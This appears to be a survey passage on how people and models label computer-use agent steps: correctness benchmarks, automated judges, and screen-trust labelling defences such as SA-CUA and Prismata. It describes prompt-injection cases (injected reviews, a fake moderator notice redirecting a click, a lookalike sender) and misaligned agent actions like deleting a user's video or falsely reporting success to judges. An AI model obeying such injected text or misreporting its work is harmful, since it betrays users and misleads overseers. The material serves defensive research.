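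Larger changes to the training method can move step accuracy and task success in opposite directions, even within one model. When *GUI-Libra* mixed in examples without written reasoning and gave more weight to the action itself, the 3B model's step score on AndroidControl fell from 45.7% to 44.5%, but the model's live success rate rose from 5.2% to 13.0% (from 6 to 15 of 115 tasks).

In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, training on tutorial videos raised the AgentNetBench score by 5.2 points, and success on the live OSWorld-Verified benchmark rose from 9.3% to 15.8%. The 15.8% figure also includes a gain from extra computation at test time, so the videos account for only part of that increase.

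Replay tests remain useful because live tests are slow, expensive and hard to repeat. Im and colleagues note that adverts, cached data and app updates can change a live task between runs, and that an update can break a success check without anyone noticing. Even in a controlled environment, OpenCUA-7B completed 26.2%, 23.9% and 23.1% of the same desktop tasks in three runs, although Wang and colleagues had turned off random sampling. Recorded screens don't change, so a developer who also keeps the prompts and matching rules fixed can test every checkpoint on them and investigate any sharp drop. Choosing between different models, or estimating how many tasks one will finish, still requires live runs.

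## Marking executed and proposed steps as right or wrong

A replay test never shows what an agent does after it leaves the recorded path. To see this, researchers can let the agent work in live software, record its trajectory, and ask people afterwards which steps were right. The labels then cover screens that the agent's own mistakes produced, and nobody has to list every valid action in advance. But labellers need a definition of a right step, and people must label each new attempt separately. Researchers therefore mostly use such labels to test automated judges, which can then mark other attempts.

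### Defining a right step by the chance of success

*CUARewardBench* defines a step as correct if it raises the chance that the attempt succeeds and incorrect if it lowers it. That chance depends on the screen the step led to, so luck can affect the label. If the agent clicks a good link and the website returns an error page, the chance of success falls, and on a literal reading the click is incorrect. The chance also depends on which agent continues from that screen, since a strong agent may recover from a mistake that would stop a weak one. The annotators judged the change in the chance of success by eye, because measuring it would have meant restarting an agent from the same screen many times.

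The team largely left out redundant actions, which are hard to identify and do much less harm than incorrect ones. The annotators also skipped most other actions and looked for "key" ones. A key good action greatly raises the chance of success, but an agent was unlikely to choose it. A key bad action greatly lowers that chance, but an agent was likely to choose it because it looks reasonable. The annotators found 182 good and 164 bad actions in 272 attempts, each under 25 steps long. Seven agents had made these attempts on OSWorld, a set of live desktop tasks. The team excluded tasks that no agent could do and tasks that at least eight of the ten agent configurations could do.

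This selection makes the test demanding, because a judge that approves whatever looks plausible will miss the bad actions. It also makes the test easier in one respect, because the judge only has to classify actions that people have already picked out. In real use it would have to find a mistake among many ordinary steps.

### Other ways to build the labels

In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label all 5,634 executed steps in their test set, CUAStepBench, which contains 278 attempts in 177 desktop, phone and web applications. A step counts as an error only if it harms the final result or if a later step uses its wrong result. A detour counts as correct if the agent recovers from it.

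The human labels in CUAStepBench have only two values, but the SeekJudge model sorts steps into nine classes, which the scorer reduces to two. Wrong actions, pointless repetitions, and false claims to have finished count as errors. The other six classes, including detours and missed warnings, count as correct. The match with the human labels is approximate. For example, clicking a menu twice to no effect counts as an error because it is a pointless repetition, but it may not harm the result.

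In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) collected labels for actions that were proposed but never executed. They took recorded screens from phone, web and desktop datasets, including AndroidControl and AgentNetBench, and had a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, propose one action for each. Human experts then judged whether each action would advance the task, and could approve it even if it differed from the recorded one. The resulting test set, OS-Critic Bench, has 738 proposals.

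Sun, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, set out to label every feasible action on a screen. Their test set, BBBench, has 591 phone screens from MobiBench, the benchmark by Im and colleagues, with about 31 candidate actions per screen. Each action belongs to one of four levels. If the instruction is to buy a black sweater, the levels are:

- **Optimal:** clicking "Buy Now".
- **Suboptimal:** clicking "Add to Cart", which advances the purchase but adds a step.
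- **Semantic distractor:** clicking the cart icon, which has to do with buying but makes no progress.
- **Unrelated error:** clicking "Back".

Three annotators labelled each action. When they disagreed, the team carried out the action in a phone emulator and checked whether the task had moved forward.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labels steps on a three-level scale. Its agents work through text and tool calls, such as web searches and shell commands, rather than a graphical interface. A step scores +1 if it is correct and makes progress, 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Opening a valid link that returns an error page scores 0, so the agent isn't penalized for bad luck.

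| Benchmark | What people labelled | Number of labels | Levels | How a harmless detour counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CUARewardBench* | Key executed actions | 346 | 2 | Mostly left out |
| CUAStepBench, Wan and colleagues | Every executed step | 5,634 | 2 | Correct |
| OS-Critic Bench, Wu and colleagues | One proposed action per screen | 738 | 2 | Depends on whether the expert thinks it advances the task |
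| BBBench, Sun and colleagues | About 31 possible actions per screen | 18,192 | 4 | Suboptimal if it makes progress, otherwise a distractor |
| AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues | Every executed step, text and tools only | 8,509 | 3 | Neutral |

In the invented run from the first section, the agent looked for the March report in the Downloads folder before finding it in Documents. CUARewardBench annotators would probably leave out the click on Downloads. The click would be correct under CUAStepBench's rules, neutral under AgentProcessBench's, and a semantic distractor under BBBench's, because it brought the agent no closer to the report. An expert working on OS-Critic Bench would have to judge the click without seeing what was in the folder. The share of "correct" steps therefore means something different in each benchmark.

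### What each design gains and loses

When every step is labelled, researchers can test whether a judge finds mistakes without help and how many false alarms it raises. However, most of the labelling work goes into correct steps, which account for about 5,100 of the 5,634 labels in CUAStepBench.

Labelling proposed actions suits a judge that has to stop an agent before it sends an email or deletes a file. It also lets researchers reuse existing recordings. But the proposed actions are never executed, so their effects remain unknown. In OS-Critic Bench, all 738 proposals also came from one small model, whose mistakes may differ from those of stronger agents.

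Using more than two levels separates wasted effort from error. The four levels of BBBench also suit systems that generate several candidate actions and pick the best, because these systems need a ranking. But the levels measure progress and relevance, so there is no separate level for harm. Opening the wrong menu and deleting the wrong message could both be labeled semantic distractors. MisActBench, the test set by Ning and colleagues, addresses whether an action goes against the user's wishes.

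Labellers also have to decide how to mark the steps that follow from a mistake. Fan and colleagues mark them all −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves on to an unrelated part of the task. If an agent misreads a price and then uses it in three otherwise correct calculations, all four steps are marked −1. This saves labellers from arguing over each calculation, but one mistake can count many times. The smallest agent that Fan and colleagues tested completed the fewest tasks, yet had a relatively high share of correct steps because it often gave up early. They therefore also test whether a judge can identify the first error.

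SeekJudge's classes are more lenient. Steps that merely carry out a wrong strategy are "off path", which counts as correct. This may partly explain why only about 9% of steps in CUAStepBench are errors, while Fan and colleagues count 62.6% of the steps in failed attempts at GAIA, a set of research questions, as wrong. The tasks and agents also differ, so the two error rates don't show which agents are more reliable.

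### Choosing cases that a judge finds hard

To find cases that would separate good judges from poor ones, Wan and colleagues ran a version of SeekJudge built on larger models over the candidate attempts. They kept the attempts for which it had low confidence in both success and failure. People then removed attempts that repeated errors already covered and balanced the rest across error types.

The resulting scores don't measure how well a judge would do on ordinary attempts, and the 9% error rate doesn't reflect how often errors occur naturally. The filter also removed attempts on which the judge was confident but wrong, which are probably the most dangerous cases in practice. Removing them could favour SeekJudge, although keeping the cases it found difficult could also count against it.

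Wan and colleagues partly checked for such a bias with AgentRewardBench, a set of web attempts they did not select. The small version of SeekJudge beat a rival, CUAJudge, by 14.0 F1 points on AgentRewardBench and by 5.7 on CUAStepBench, so the selection doesn't seem to have inflated SeekJudge's lead on whole attempts. AgentRewardBench has no step labels, so it can't show whether the selection inflated the lead on steps.

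### Accuracy when errors are rare

About 500 of the 5,634 steps in CUAStepBench are errors, so a judge that marks every step correct is right about 91% of the time but finds no errors. Wan and colleagues therefore report F1, with errors as the positive cases.

Assuming exactly 500 errors, the published precision and recall figures give approximate counts for two real judges:

| Judge | Errors found | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
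|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks every step correct | 0 | 0 | 91.1% | 0% |
| CUAJudge, using Qwen3-VL-8B | 63 | 31 | 91.7% | 21.2% |
| SeekJudge, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 226 | 90.9% | 45.7% |
| Marks every step an error | 500 | 5,134 | 8.9% | 16.3% |

SeekJudge would be less accurate than a judge that never flags anything, because its precision was only 48.7%. Compared with marking every step correct, each correct flag removes one mistake and each false alarm adds one, so flagging improves accuracy only if more than half the flags are right. CUAJudge has the highest accuracy in the table because it flags few steps, but it misses seven out of eight errors.

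BBBench has the opposite imbalance. About 88% of its candidate actions are distractors or unrelated errors, so a judge that rejected everything would be about 88% accurate. *CUARewardBench* is deliberately balanced, with nearly equal numbers of good and bad actions, and a judge that approves everything is right only 53% of the time. Accuracy is therefore a reasonable measure for *CUARewardBench*, but it gives little indication of how many false alarms a judge would raise over a full attempt.

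### How well judges do

SeekJudge had the best step-level result that Wan and colleagues reported on CUAStepBench, with an F1 of 45.7%, but it found only 43% of the errors. It first condenses each step into a few lines of text. A language model then reads this summary and queries a second model about single screenshots before deciding. SeekJudge-9B, a cheaper version trained for the purpose, scored 38.0%, about the same as CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini. OS-Themis scored 15.5%, no better than flagging every step. CUAJudge and OS-Themis were not designed to label steps, so Wan and colleagues gave them SeekJudge's instructions for doing so.

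Judges have become better at classifying the key actions in *CUARewardBench*. The best single model in the original tests, GLM-4.5V, classified 67.9% of them correctly. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) reached 81.2% with Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 77.7% for GPT-5. With simpler instructions, Qwen3.6-27B classified only 67.3% correctly and caught 37% of the bad actions, whereas with the new method it caught 73%.

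Shang and colleagues' method divides an attempt into groups of consecutive actions with the same subgoal, such as finding a file. The judge scores each action on whether it worked and whether it helped the subgoal, using later actions in the group as evidence. It then scores the whole group on whether it helped the task, and combines the two:

action's final score = action score × [ε + (1 − ε) × group score]

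The constant ε lets an action keep some credit even when its group scores zero. An action's combined score is high only if its own score and its group's score are both high. A well-aimed click that opens the wrong file therefore loses credit once later steps reveal the mistake.

Despite its 81.2% accuracy on balanced cases, the judge would raise many false alarms on full attempts. It rejected 11.5% of good actions and caught 73.2% of bad ones. At those rates, on 5,634 steps with 500 errors, it would find about 366 errors and raise about 590 false alarms. Its accuracy would be 87%, lower than if it marked every step correct, and its F1 would be about 50%. There could be fewer false alarms in practice, because ordinary correct steps may be easier to recognise than the non-obvious ones in *CUARewardBench*.

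Letting judges abstain can reduce the number of wrong verdicts. *CUARewardBench* combined three judge configurations and accepted a verdict only when all three agreed. The published rates imply that the combination gave a verdict on about 156 of the 346 actions and was right on about 129 of those, or 83%. It left more than half the actions without a label, which may be acceptable when selecting training data but not when monitoring an agent.

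Judging an action before the agent executes it seems at least as difficult. On OS-Critic Bench, GPT-5 was right 68.2% of the time and OS-Oracle-7B, the small judge that Wu and colleagues trained, was right 68.0% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

In BBBench, judges have the most trouble telling a suboptimal action, which works but is inefficient, from a distractor, which is plausible but doesn't work. Sun and colleagues measured how often a judge gave the better of two actions the higher score, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-5 managed this for 77% of pairs with an optimal and a suboptimal action, but only 60% of pairs with a suboptimal action and a distractor. The best result on the second comparison was 62%, by Gemini 3 Pro, and several judges were below 50%. Many judges therefore can't reliably tell suboptimal actions from distractors. BBBench has only 652 suboptimal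 actions, so these figures come from a small part of the data.

Fan and colleagues found a similar weakness in judges of text and tool agents. The best judge matched the human label on 81.6% of steps, but it had particular trouble with neutral steps, often labeling them correct. It identified the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 65.8% of attempts.

### Why judges make mistakes

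Judges tend to be too lenient. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of whole attempts and found that they accepted failed attempts far more often than they rejected successful ones. The judges relied more on the agent's account of what it had done than on the screenshots, so an agent that wrongly reports success can mislead them.

The *CUARewardBench* team examined 53 wrong verdicts by GLM-4.5V. These were also verdicts on whole attempts, so the proportions may differ for single steps.

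| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 19 | The judge saw that the agent had set the decimal separator correctly, then argued itself out of that conclusion. |
| Misread screen | 16 | The agent struck through a line except for its last few characters, and the judge missed the gap. |
| Misunderstood action | 9 | The agent clicked "OK", but the judge thought it hadn't confirmed the dialog. |
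| Missing application knowledge | 8 | The task was to enlarge the text, but the agent magnified the whole screen. The judge didn't know that Ubuntu has separate settings for these. |
| Evidence not on screen | 1 | The task was to compress an image to under 600KB, but no screenshot showed the file size. |

Only the last case was impossible to judge from screenshots, and a script could have settled it by checking the file. Marking each click's position on the screenshots makes the judge less likely to misinterpret actions. Missing knowledge is harder to fix, because the judge may be wrong about how the software works in the same way as the agent.

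Showing a judge more screenshots can make it misread them. Wan and colleagues took 123 attempts that a single screenshot could settle and always included that screenshot. As they added others from the same attempt, the F1 of CUAJudge with Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 68% to 61%. Adding meaningless images of the same size did not cause this drop, so the competing content caused it, not the length of the input. This supports SeekJudge's approach of asking about one screenshot at a time. When Wan and colleagues removed that approach from SeekJudge, its F1 on steps fell from 45.7% to 38.7%.

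Judges also differ in how much of the attempt they see. In the *CUARewardBench* tests, GLM-4.5V caught 45% of bad actions when it saw the attempt only up to the step in question, and 68% when it saw the whole attempt. But it also approved fewer good actions, down from 89% to 66%, and its overall accuracy barely changed. The extra context may not explain the whole difference, because the whole-attempt prompt also asked the judge to identify redundant steps and the first error, which may have made it stricter.

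### Training agents on imperfect labels

Labels from an unreliable judge can still help to train an agent. *STEVE* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, March 2025), an early example, used GPT-4o to compare the screens before and after each action and mark the action right or wrong. An agent that learned from both right and wrong actions did better than one that only imitated good examples.

Wu and colleagues later found GPT-4o's labels less useful for training a judge. Their base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was right 58.3% of the time on OS-Critic Bench before any training as a judge. After training on 50,000 correct actions and 50,000 that GPT-4o had marked wrong, its accuracy fell to 55.4%. It reached 60.0% when the team replaced GPT-4o's examples with actions they had deliberately made wrong, for example by moving a click to another button or ending a task too early. These differences are small for a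 test of 738 actions, but they suggest that deliberately altered actions are more dependable examples of errors than actions a model has marked wrong.

Wan and colleagues used SeekJudge's scores as a training reward for an agent that edits presentations. Adding the average step score to the reward raised success on held-out tasks from 33.6% to 38.8%. Across six combinations of model and software, however, rewarding each step separately was not consistently better than using the average. The labels seem good enough to help compare attempts, but there is less evidence that they are good enough for assigning credit to individual actions.

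### The labour involved

Wu and colleagues decided against taking step labels from the final result, although this would need almost no human work. A successful attempt can contain many useless actions, and a failed one doesn't show which action caused the failure, so someone has to read the attempt to label its steps.

For OSReward, three people independently read every screenshot, action and written thought in each attempt, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Sun and colleagues report that this took roughly 800 hours for 1,019 attempts, including a further check of the hardest cases. That is about 47 minutes of human work per attempt for an overall verdict, a few ratings and the causes of failure. At that rate, verdicts for the 278 attempts in CUAStepBench would take about 220 hours, not including labels for individual steps.

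Wan and colleagues used a lighter procedure, in which the same annotator checked each label twice. Codex, an AI system, then flagged 51 labels as suspicious. Two annotators reviewed these labels, corrected 12, and discarded seven cases they couldn't settle. The 12 corrections are 4.3% of the 278 attempts, so the review seems to have covered verdicts on whole attempts, not individual steps.

An independent expert who judged the same attempts without seeing the labels matched 80.9% of the final verdicts. The expert did not label steps, so there is no human score to compare with SeekJudge's 45.7%. Fan and colleagues had two people label every step in AgentProcessBench. The two agreed on 89.1% of the steps, but they could consult official solutions and suggestions from three language models.

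## Marking which parts of the screen can be trusted

People or software can produce content trust labels before any agent has attempted the task because, unlike correctness labels, they describe the screen rather than an agent's actions.

When an agent reads mail through a text-based tool, the sender, subject and body arrive as separate fields, so a developer can mark the body field as untrusted once and have the label apply to every message. A screenshot has no such fields. In an example from Choudhary and colleagues, a shop's editing page shows a customer's review, an advert, and a form with Title and Description boxes. The shop's software drew the form and outsiders supplied the review and the advert, but the agent receives them all as one image. A sentence in the review could persuade the agent to fill in the wrong box, and the advert could mislead it about where the right box is.

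Four systems from 2026 label parts of the screen and use the labels to protect the agent. Three cover the untrusted regions before the main model sees the screen. If that model needs information from a covered region, it sends a question to a second model, which can read the region but can't operate the computer. The fourth, Prismata, removes untrusted content that the task doesn't need and makes the remaining untrusted content read-only. In all four, a wrong label either exposes the agent to untrusted text or keeps it from using safe content.

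### Who wrote it and who can change it

An obvious way to label content is by its author. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) starts from a slightly wider definition, in which content is untrusted if the page's owner can't vouch for it, even if the owner fetched it from elsewhere. But the paper's prompt asking a model to find such content is close to an authorship test. It covers free text and media that a third party wrote or uploaded and that could contain an injection, including usernames but not scores and totals that the platform computes.

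Seip and colleagues use the definition from the first section, that content is untrusted if anyone except the site's operator can change what it displays. The table applies both tests to some common items and adds a third, whether the item has room for an instruction.

| Item | Did an outsider write it? | Can an outsider change what it shows? | Could it hold an instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on a forum post | No, the forum's software prints it | Yes, by choosing when to post | No |
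| Price in a shop that sets its own prices | No | No | No |
| Price set by a marketplace seller | Yes | Yes | No |
| Username | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the site allows long names |
| Comment | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two tests give different results only for the timestamp. They would also give different results for the number of open issues in a software project, because the site counts the issues but anyone can increase the count by filing one.

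The third test seems closer to what a defender cares about, but it requires detailed knowledge of each platform. For example, Seip and colleagues note that GitHub offers a fixed set of eight emoji reactions, whereas GitLab and the chat program RocketChat accept custom images, which an attacker could design. They believe influence is easier to judge consistently, but they report no inter-annotator agreement to support this.

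Their definition marks many harmless items as untrusted, so SA-CUA, the system they built, makes an exception for short values. It shows an untrusted item if its whole text matches one of 24 fixed patterns for things like prices, dates and file sizes. The exception doesn't apply if other items in the same row or column would appear too, because together they might spell out a sentence.

A short value can't give the agent an order, but it can still be false. Nikolić and colleagues describe an agent that has to find a project called "dotfiles" in a list of hidden names. The agent asks the second model about each name in turn and acts on the first yes, so one false yes can send it to an attacker's project. Similarly, a marketplace seller's false price could pass SA-CUA's pattern check and mislead an agent looking for the cheapest offer.

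Labellers also have to decide who the operator is. Nikolić and colleagues treat a shop's official product listings as trusted because they trust the shop. Choudhary and colleagues trust only the developer of the shop's software, so they label product names, pictures and descriptions as untrusted. The two sets of rules would produce conflicting labels on almost every product page.

Desktop programs have no site operator. Seip and colleagues treat a program's menus and toolbars as trusted and the open document as untrusted, unless the user wrote the file. A terminal window is trusted until a command prints text the user didn't write, such as a downloaded page. Labels can therefore change during a task, and they also have to follow text that moves. If an agent copies a review into the shop's Description box, the box now contains text from a customer, and Secure-CUA, the system Choudhary and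 colleagues built, covers it from then on.

### Ways of making the labels

Site owners are in the best position to label their own pages, because they know which components display other people's text. In the main version of Untrusted Content Masking, the owner tags each untrusted element. The work seems manageable, since Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 CSS selectors per site when they labelled GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand. A CSS selector is a pattern that picks out page elements by features such as type or class name, so one selector can cover every comment on a site. However, owners have to be willing to add the tags. The closest precedent Nikolić and colleagues give is OpenAI's request that sites add accessibility tags to help its ChatGPT Atlas browser.

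Researchers can write the same kind of rules without the owner, but each new application needs its own list. Choudhary and colleagues wrote lists for four applications, with 18 entries for a forum, 24 for a shop, 66 for GitLab and 123 for the shop's administration pages, where customer names, addresses and orders appear in many places. Their security proof assumes that these rules cover everything an attacker could control, but they did not test this assumption.

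Automatic labelling avoids this work, but a model that reads a page to find the untrusted parts may obey an injection it finds there. Nikolić and colleagues therefore strip the page first. They replace each piece of text with a note of its length and anonymise links and image names, but keep the page's structure and class names such as "post-title". The model receives the stripped page with a short description of the site and returns selectors for the untrusted parts. In later rounds it looks for any it has missed. Booking.com was the hardest case in one respect, because most of its class names are meaningless strings and the model had to rely on the layout and a few informative tags.

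*Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli et al., 2026) lets the model read the page's text, but only one layer at a time. A web page is a tree of elements, in which large sections contain smaller ones, down to single buttons and lines of text. Starting from the top, the model assigns each element to one of four sources: the site's developer, a user, a business that the site hosts (such as a marketplace seller), or an external party (such as an advertiser). It sees the element and everything that encloses it, but nothing inside or beside it. The model can often use a heading such as "Reviews" to mark a whole branch as user content before it has seen any reviews. Everything in the branch inherits that label, and no element can be more trusted than the one that encloses it.

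This order limits what an attacker's text can affect, but Villa and colleagues acknowledge that a model might label an element more accurately if it could see the element's contents. If the model wrongly labels a large section near the top of the page as untrusted, the agent may lose access to every button inside it.

SA-CUA starts with the page's content covered and looks for parts to reveal. A model writes the rules for each type of page in four stages:

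1. It receives only the site's name and category, and describes who runs the site and where users can add content.
2. It receives a skeleton of the page, with lengths in place of text, and proposes areas to trust, such as the top navigation bar.
3. It learns how many elements each rule would reveal and revises its rules.
4. It reads the text that each rule would reveal and checks that the operator wrote all of it. It can delete rules at this stage but can't add any, so an injection can't gain trust that the earlier stages didn't grant.

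Ordinary code then applies further checks, such as discarding most rules that would reveal more than half of a page. It also covers trusted text of four or more characters if the same text appears in an untrusted element, in case an attacker has got a message repeated in a trusted place.

SA-CUA works from the accessibility tree, and starting from a covered screen also protects it against faults in that tree. On Booking.com, for instance, the visible price is missing from the tree. SA-CUA hides whatever it can't match to a rule, so when the tree has a gap, the agent loses information instead of being exposed to an attack. Untrusted Content Masking, by contrast, leaves visible whatever its selectors miss.

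### A hand-labelled test set

To compare the two defaults, Seip and colleagues labelled 160 screen captures by hand: 78 of public web pages, 45 of desktop programs, and 37 of the websites they host for their own experiments. They divided each capture into rows, each a visible element that shows something no other row covers. Of the 20,744 rows, 12,229 are trusted and 8,515 are untrusted. The untrusted rows consist of 2,048 short values, such as prices and dates, and 6,467 rows of free text, which could carry an injection.

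Two models, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.6-Luna, each wrote rules for both systems. Untrusted Content Masking works only on web pages, so the first two columns of results cover the 115 web captures.

| System and model | Untrusted free text left visible, web | Trusted rows hidden, web | Trusted rows hidden, all captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-CUA, Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 76.9% | 76.8% |
| SA-CUA, GPT-5.6-Luna | 0% | 56.3% | 61.8% |
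| Untrusted Content Masking, Qwen3.8-27B | 44.1% | 5.2% | Not applicable |
| Untrusted Content Masking, GPT-5.6-Luna | 36.7% | 4.7% | Not applicable |

SA-CUA also left no untrusted free text visible on the desktop captures. Before the fourth stage of its rule-writing, GPT-5.6-Luna's rules would have exposed six rows of such text. That stage deleted about one rule per capture, which hid all six rows but also raised the share of trusted rows hidden from 54.7% to 61.8%.

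### What each kind of error costs

If the system leaves a stranger's text visible, an injection can reach the model that controls the computer, and the security guarantee fails even if every other label on the page is right. Hiding a trusted button can make a task slower or impossible, but it gives an attacker no influence. Seip and colleagues therefore set out to expose no untrusted free text and accepted a lot of unnecessary hiding.

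An injection can fail even when the agent sees it. Nikolić and colleagues deliberately marked one untrusted element as trusted, the description field where a set of attacks on GitLab placed their text. The attacks then succeeded 6% of the time against an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 17% with no defence and zero with correct labels. The test was small, with 12 attack goals, but it shows that a low attack rate is weak evidence of good labels. Checking the labels row by row is a much more sensitive test.

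Hiding too much of the screen makes an agent less useful for ordinary tasks. On 99 harmless web tasks, SA-CUA completed about 50%, against 91% to 92% for an unprotected agent. In some failed attempts, the agent had identified the control it needed but couldn't find it on the covered screen. Other tasks failed because they required the agent to act on information that no trusted source could confirm, such as an account number that appeared only in untrusted text. Better labels would help only with the first kind of failure.

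Hand-written labels seem to reduce task completion far less. Over 6,000 runs on harmless tasks, Secure-CUA completed 53.6% of tasks and an unprotected agent 55.1%. The two systems differ in more than their labels and were tested on different tasks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labelling. It does show that an agent can complete nearly as many tasks when untrusted content is covered.

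SA-CUA's caution also limits how its labels can be used. With GPT-5.6-Luna and without the exception for short values, it hid about 8,400 untrusted rows and 7,561 trusted ones, so almost half of the rows it hid were trusted. That may be tolerable in a defence, but using these labels to count how often agents rely on untrusted content would badly inflate the figure.

### How far to rely on the comparison

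Seip and colleagues built one of the two systems, chose the captures, and labelled them by their own definition of untrusted content, which is broader than the one used by the other system, Untrusted Content Masking. The effect of this difference is clearest for short values. Untrusted Content Masking left 94% to 95% of the untrusted short values visible, but its prompt excludes counts and scores computed by the platform. The difference probably explains less of the result for free text, since both definitions cover comments, reviews and usernames.

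Nikolić and colleagues found much better results in their own test, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the labelling model. Their published rates imply that it missed about 7% of untrusted element types on Booking.com, 11% on GitLab and none on Reddit. But they counted types of element, so missing the usernames on a page with 50 comments would be one error, when it could be 50 in a row-by-row count. They also gave credit when the model marked an element directly inside or around the correct one. The pages and models also differed, and the published figures don't show how much each difference contributed to the gap between roughly 10% and roughly 40%.

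The zero for SA-CUA comes from 6,467 rows, but rows on the same page tend to be right or wrong together, so they are much weaker evidence than 6,467 independent trials. If each of the 160 captures counts as one trial, the result is compatible with a leak on up to about 2% of similar screens. A few captures also strongly affect the totals, since seven LibreOffice screens contain 34% of all the untrusted rows.

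In that test, Seip and colleagues scored the rules on the same captures the model had written them for. In real use an agent keeps meeting new pages, so they also tried rules from one capture on another. Rules from a page with the same address pattern, such as another post on the same forum, still exposed no untrusted free text. Rules from a different kind of page on the same site exposed 707 elements, or 4.8% of the untrusted free text. SA-CUA therefore reuses web rules only where the address pattern matches, and writes new ones otherwise.

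### How often a stranger's text surrounds a button

As a second safeguard, Prismata has a model judge, for each button, link or text box, whether the user's task requires it. The model receives only the element's path, which is the element itself and the larger elements that enclose it, so an injection elsewhere on the page can't influence the judgement. The safeguard is weaker where an outsider's content encloses something clickable, because an injection could then be on the path.

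To find out how often this happens, Villa and colleagues examined 5,664 web pages, half from a broad crawl of popular sites and half from the recordings in Mind2Web. They found 90,408 paths that led to untrusted content. In 1,086 of these (1.2%), the untrusted element contained something an agent could click or fill in. All but 94 of the 1,086 had a sign higher up the path, such as a heading, that would let Prismata mark the branch as untrusted before reading the outsider's text. Seventy-nine of those 94 were ordinary links, and following a link shouldn't change anything on a well-built site. The other 15 were controls such as buttons and text boxes.

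The percentages make the risk to an agent that visits many pages look smaller than it is. The 1,086 cases amount to about one for every five pages, and the 94 cases without a warning sign amount to about one for every 60. The denominator of the 1.2% includes every piece of untrusted text, clickable or not, so the figure is not the share of clickable items that outsiders control.

Models made all of these labels, with one marking the outsiders' content and another looking for warning signs. Villa and colleagues adjusted the first model's prompt against pages they had checked by hand, but they did not measure the model's accuracy on the full set. Outsiders' content is probably hardest for the model to recognise where the page has no helpful headings or class names. The count of 94 is meant to capture those cases, so the true number could be higher.

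Villa and colleagues compared Prismata's labelling with a human expert's on a separate set of 20 pages from five test websites. The expert needed about an hour per page. For each of six models, they compared which elements the model's labels and the expert's labels kept available to the agent. The expert would also have kept at least 93% of the elements that each model kept. For the most cautious model, GPT-5.4-nano, this figure was 98.7%, but the model kept only 82.7% of what the expert would have kept. A page could still contain one dangerous mistake despite these averages. Because only one expert labelled the pages, we also can't tell how much two people would disagree. Villa and colleagues present the expert's labels as a reference for comparing models, not as ground truth.

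### Labelling a click by where it lands

A click command contains only a pair of coordinates, so the same command can press a toolbar button or open a stranger's link. SA-CUA gives each click the label of the region it lands in and refuses clicks in untrusted regions. A drag must begin and end in trusted regions, and the agent generally can't type while a covered element has the keyboard focus. Scrolling is always allowed. In Prismata, the agent names the element it wants to click instead of giving coordinates, and the software checks whether that element is available, read-only or removed.

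Some tasks require the agent to click something that SA-CUA has covered, such as a message from a colleague. The agent can ask the system to reveal it by supplying a detail from a trusted source. In the test with the lookalike sender, SA-CUA hid every name in the inbox. The agent looked up the colleague's address in the user's contact book, and the system revealed only the message from that exact address.

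A trusted region can still be the wrong place to click. Choudhary and colleagues showed this with an attack on CaMeL-CUA, an earlier defence that writes a program for the whole task before it looks at the screen. The program correctly specified the upvote button on a particular forum post, but a fake moderator notice on the page said that the voting buttons had moved. In four of five runs, the model that locates buttons returned the position of another post's downvote button. Covering the notice would have removed the misleading text, but labelling the click by its region would not have revealed the mistake, because both buttons are part of the forum's own interface.

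The sharing panel in the invented example is similarly ambiguous. The file program draws a Send button beside each "Priya Nair", and no outsider can change the word on either button. The harmful click at step 6 lands on trusted content if the labeller treats the button as its own region, but on untrusted content if the whole entry is one region, because the lookalike address came from a stranger's message. Either way, the action needs its own label to show whether the agent was following the stranger's request.

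## Marking whether an action serves the user

Whether a click on Send in the invented sharing panel serves the user depends on what the user asked for and what the agent has already done. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) expresses this as a function:

H(aₜ, Trₜ₋₁, o₀) = 1 if the action serves the user's objective, and 0 if it does not

Here aₜ is the proposed action, Trₜ₋₁ is the trajectory so far, and o₀ is the user's objective. A separate function evaluates the trajectory as a whole, because a run can stay on task overall and still contain an action that doesn't serve the objective. For example, an assistant might suggest recipes as its user asked but also turn on the microphone to record the room.

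MisActBench, the benchmark by Ning and colleagues, has labels of this kind for 2,264 steps on desktop computers and websites.

### What counts as misaligned

An action is aligned if it meets all three conditions in the first section. Otherwise it is misaligned, and the condition it breaks determines its category.

| Condition | Category if the action breaks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the action to serve the user's instruction | Malicious instruction following | Opening ten terminal windows because injected text in a document calls for it |
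| The action has no unauthorised or undesired consequences | Harmful unintended behaviour | Deleting the user's video after extracting its subtitles |
| The action can reasonably count as contributing to the task | Other task-irrelevant behaviour | Opening an unrelated application |

Under the guidelines, annotators should mark an action as aligned if it could plausibly support the task, even if it is slow, exploratory or unsuccessful. Looking through menus, undoing a mistake and checking that a download exists all count as aligned.

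The guidelines are much stricter about injected instructions. An agent that obeys one counts as misaligned even if no harm follows, for instance if a pop-up gets it to click an advert.

Some published examples show that the lenient rule is hard to apply. In one, the user wants help aligning text with tab stops, and the agent selects all the text and clicks a toolbar button that opens the Print dialog. The reference label is "task-irrelevant", but if the agent was aiming for a formatting button, the click was a failed attempt, which the definition allows. In another example, the user wants to copy a software project from GitHub, and the agent closes the file manager. The reference label is "aligned", because closing an unneeded window can be a sensible step before opening a terminal.

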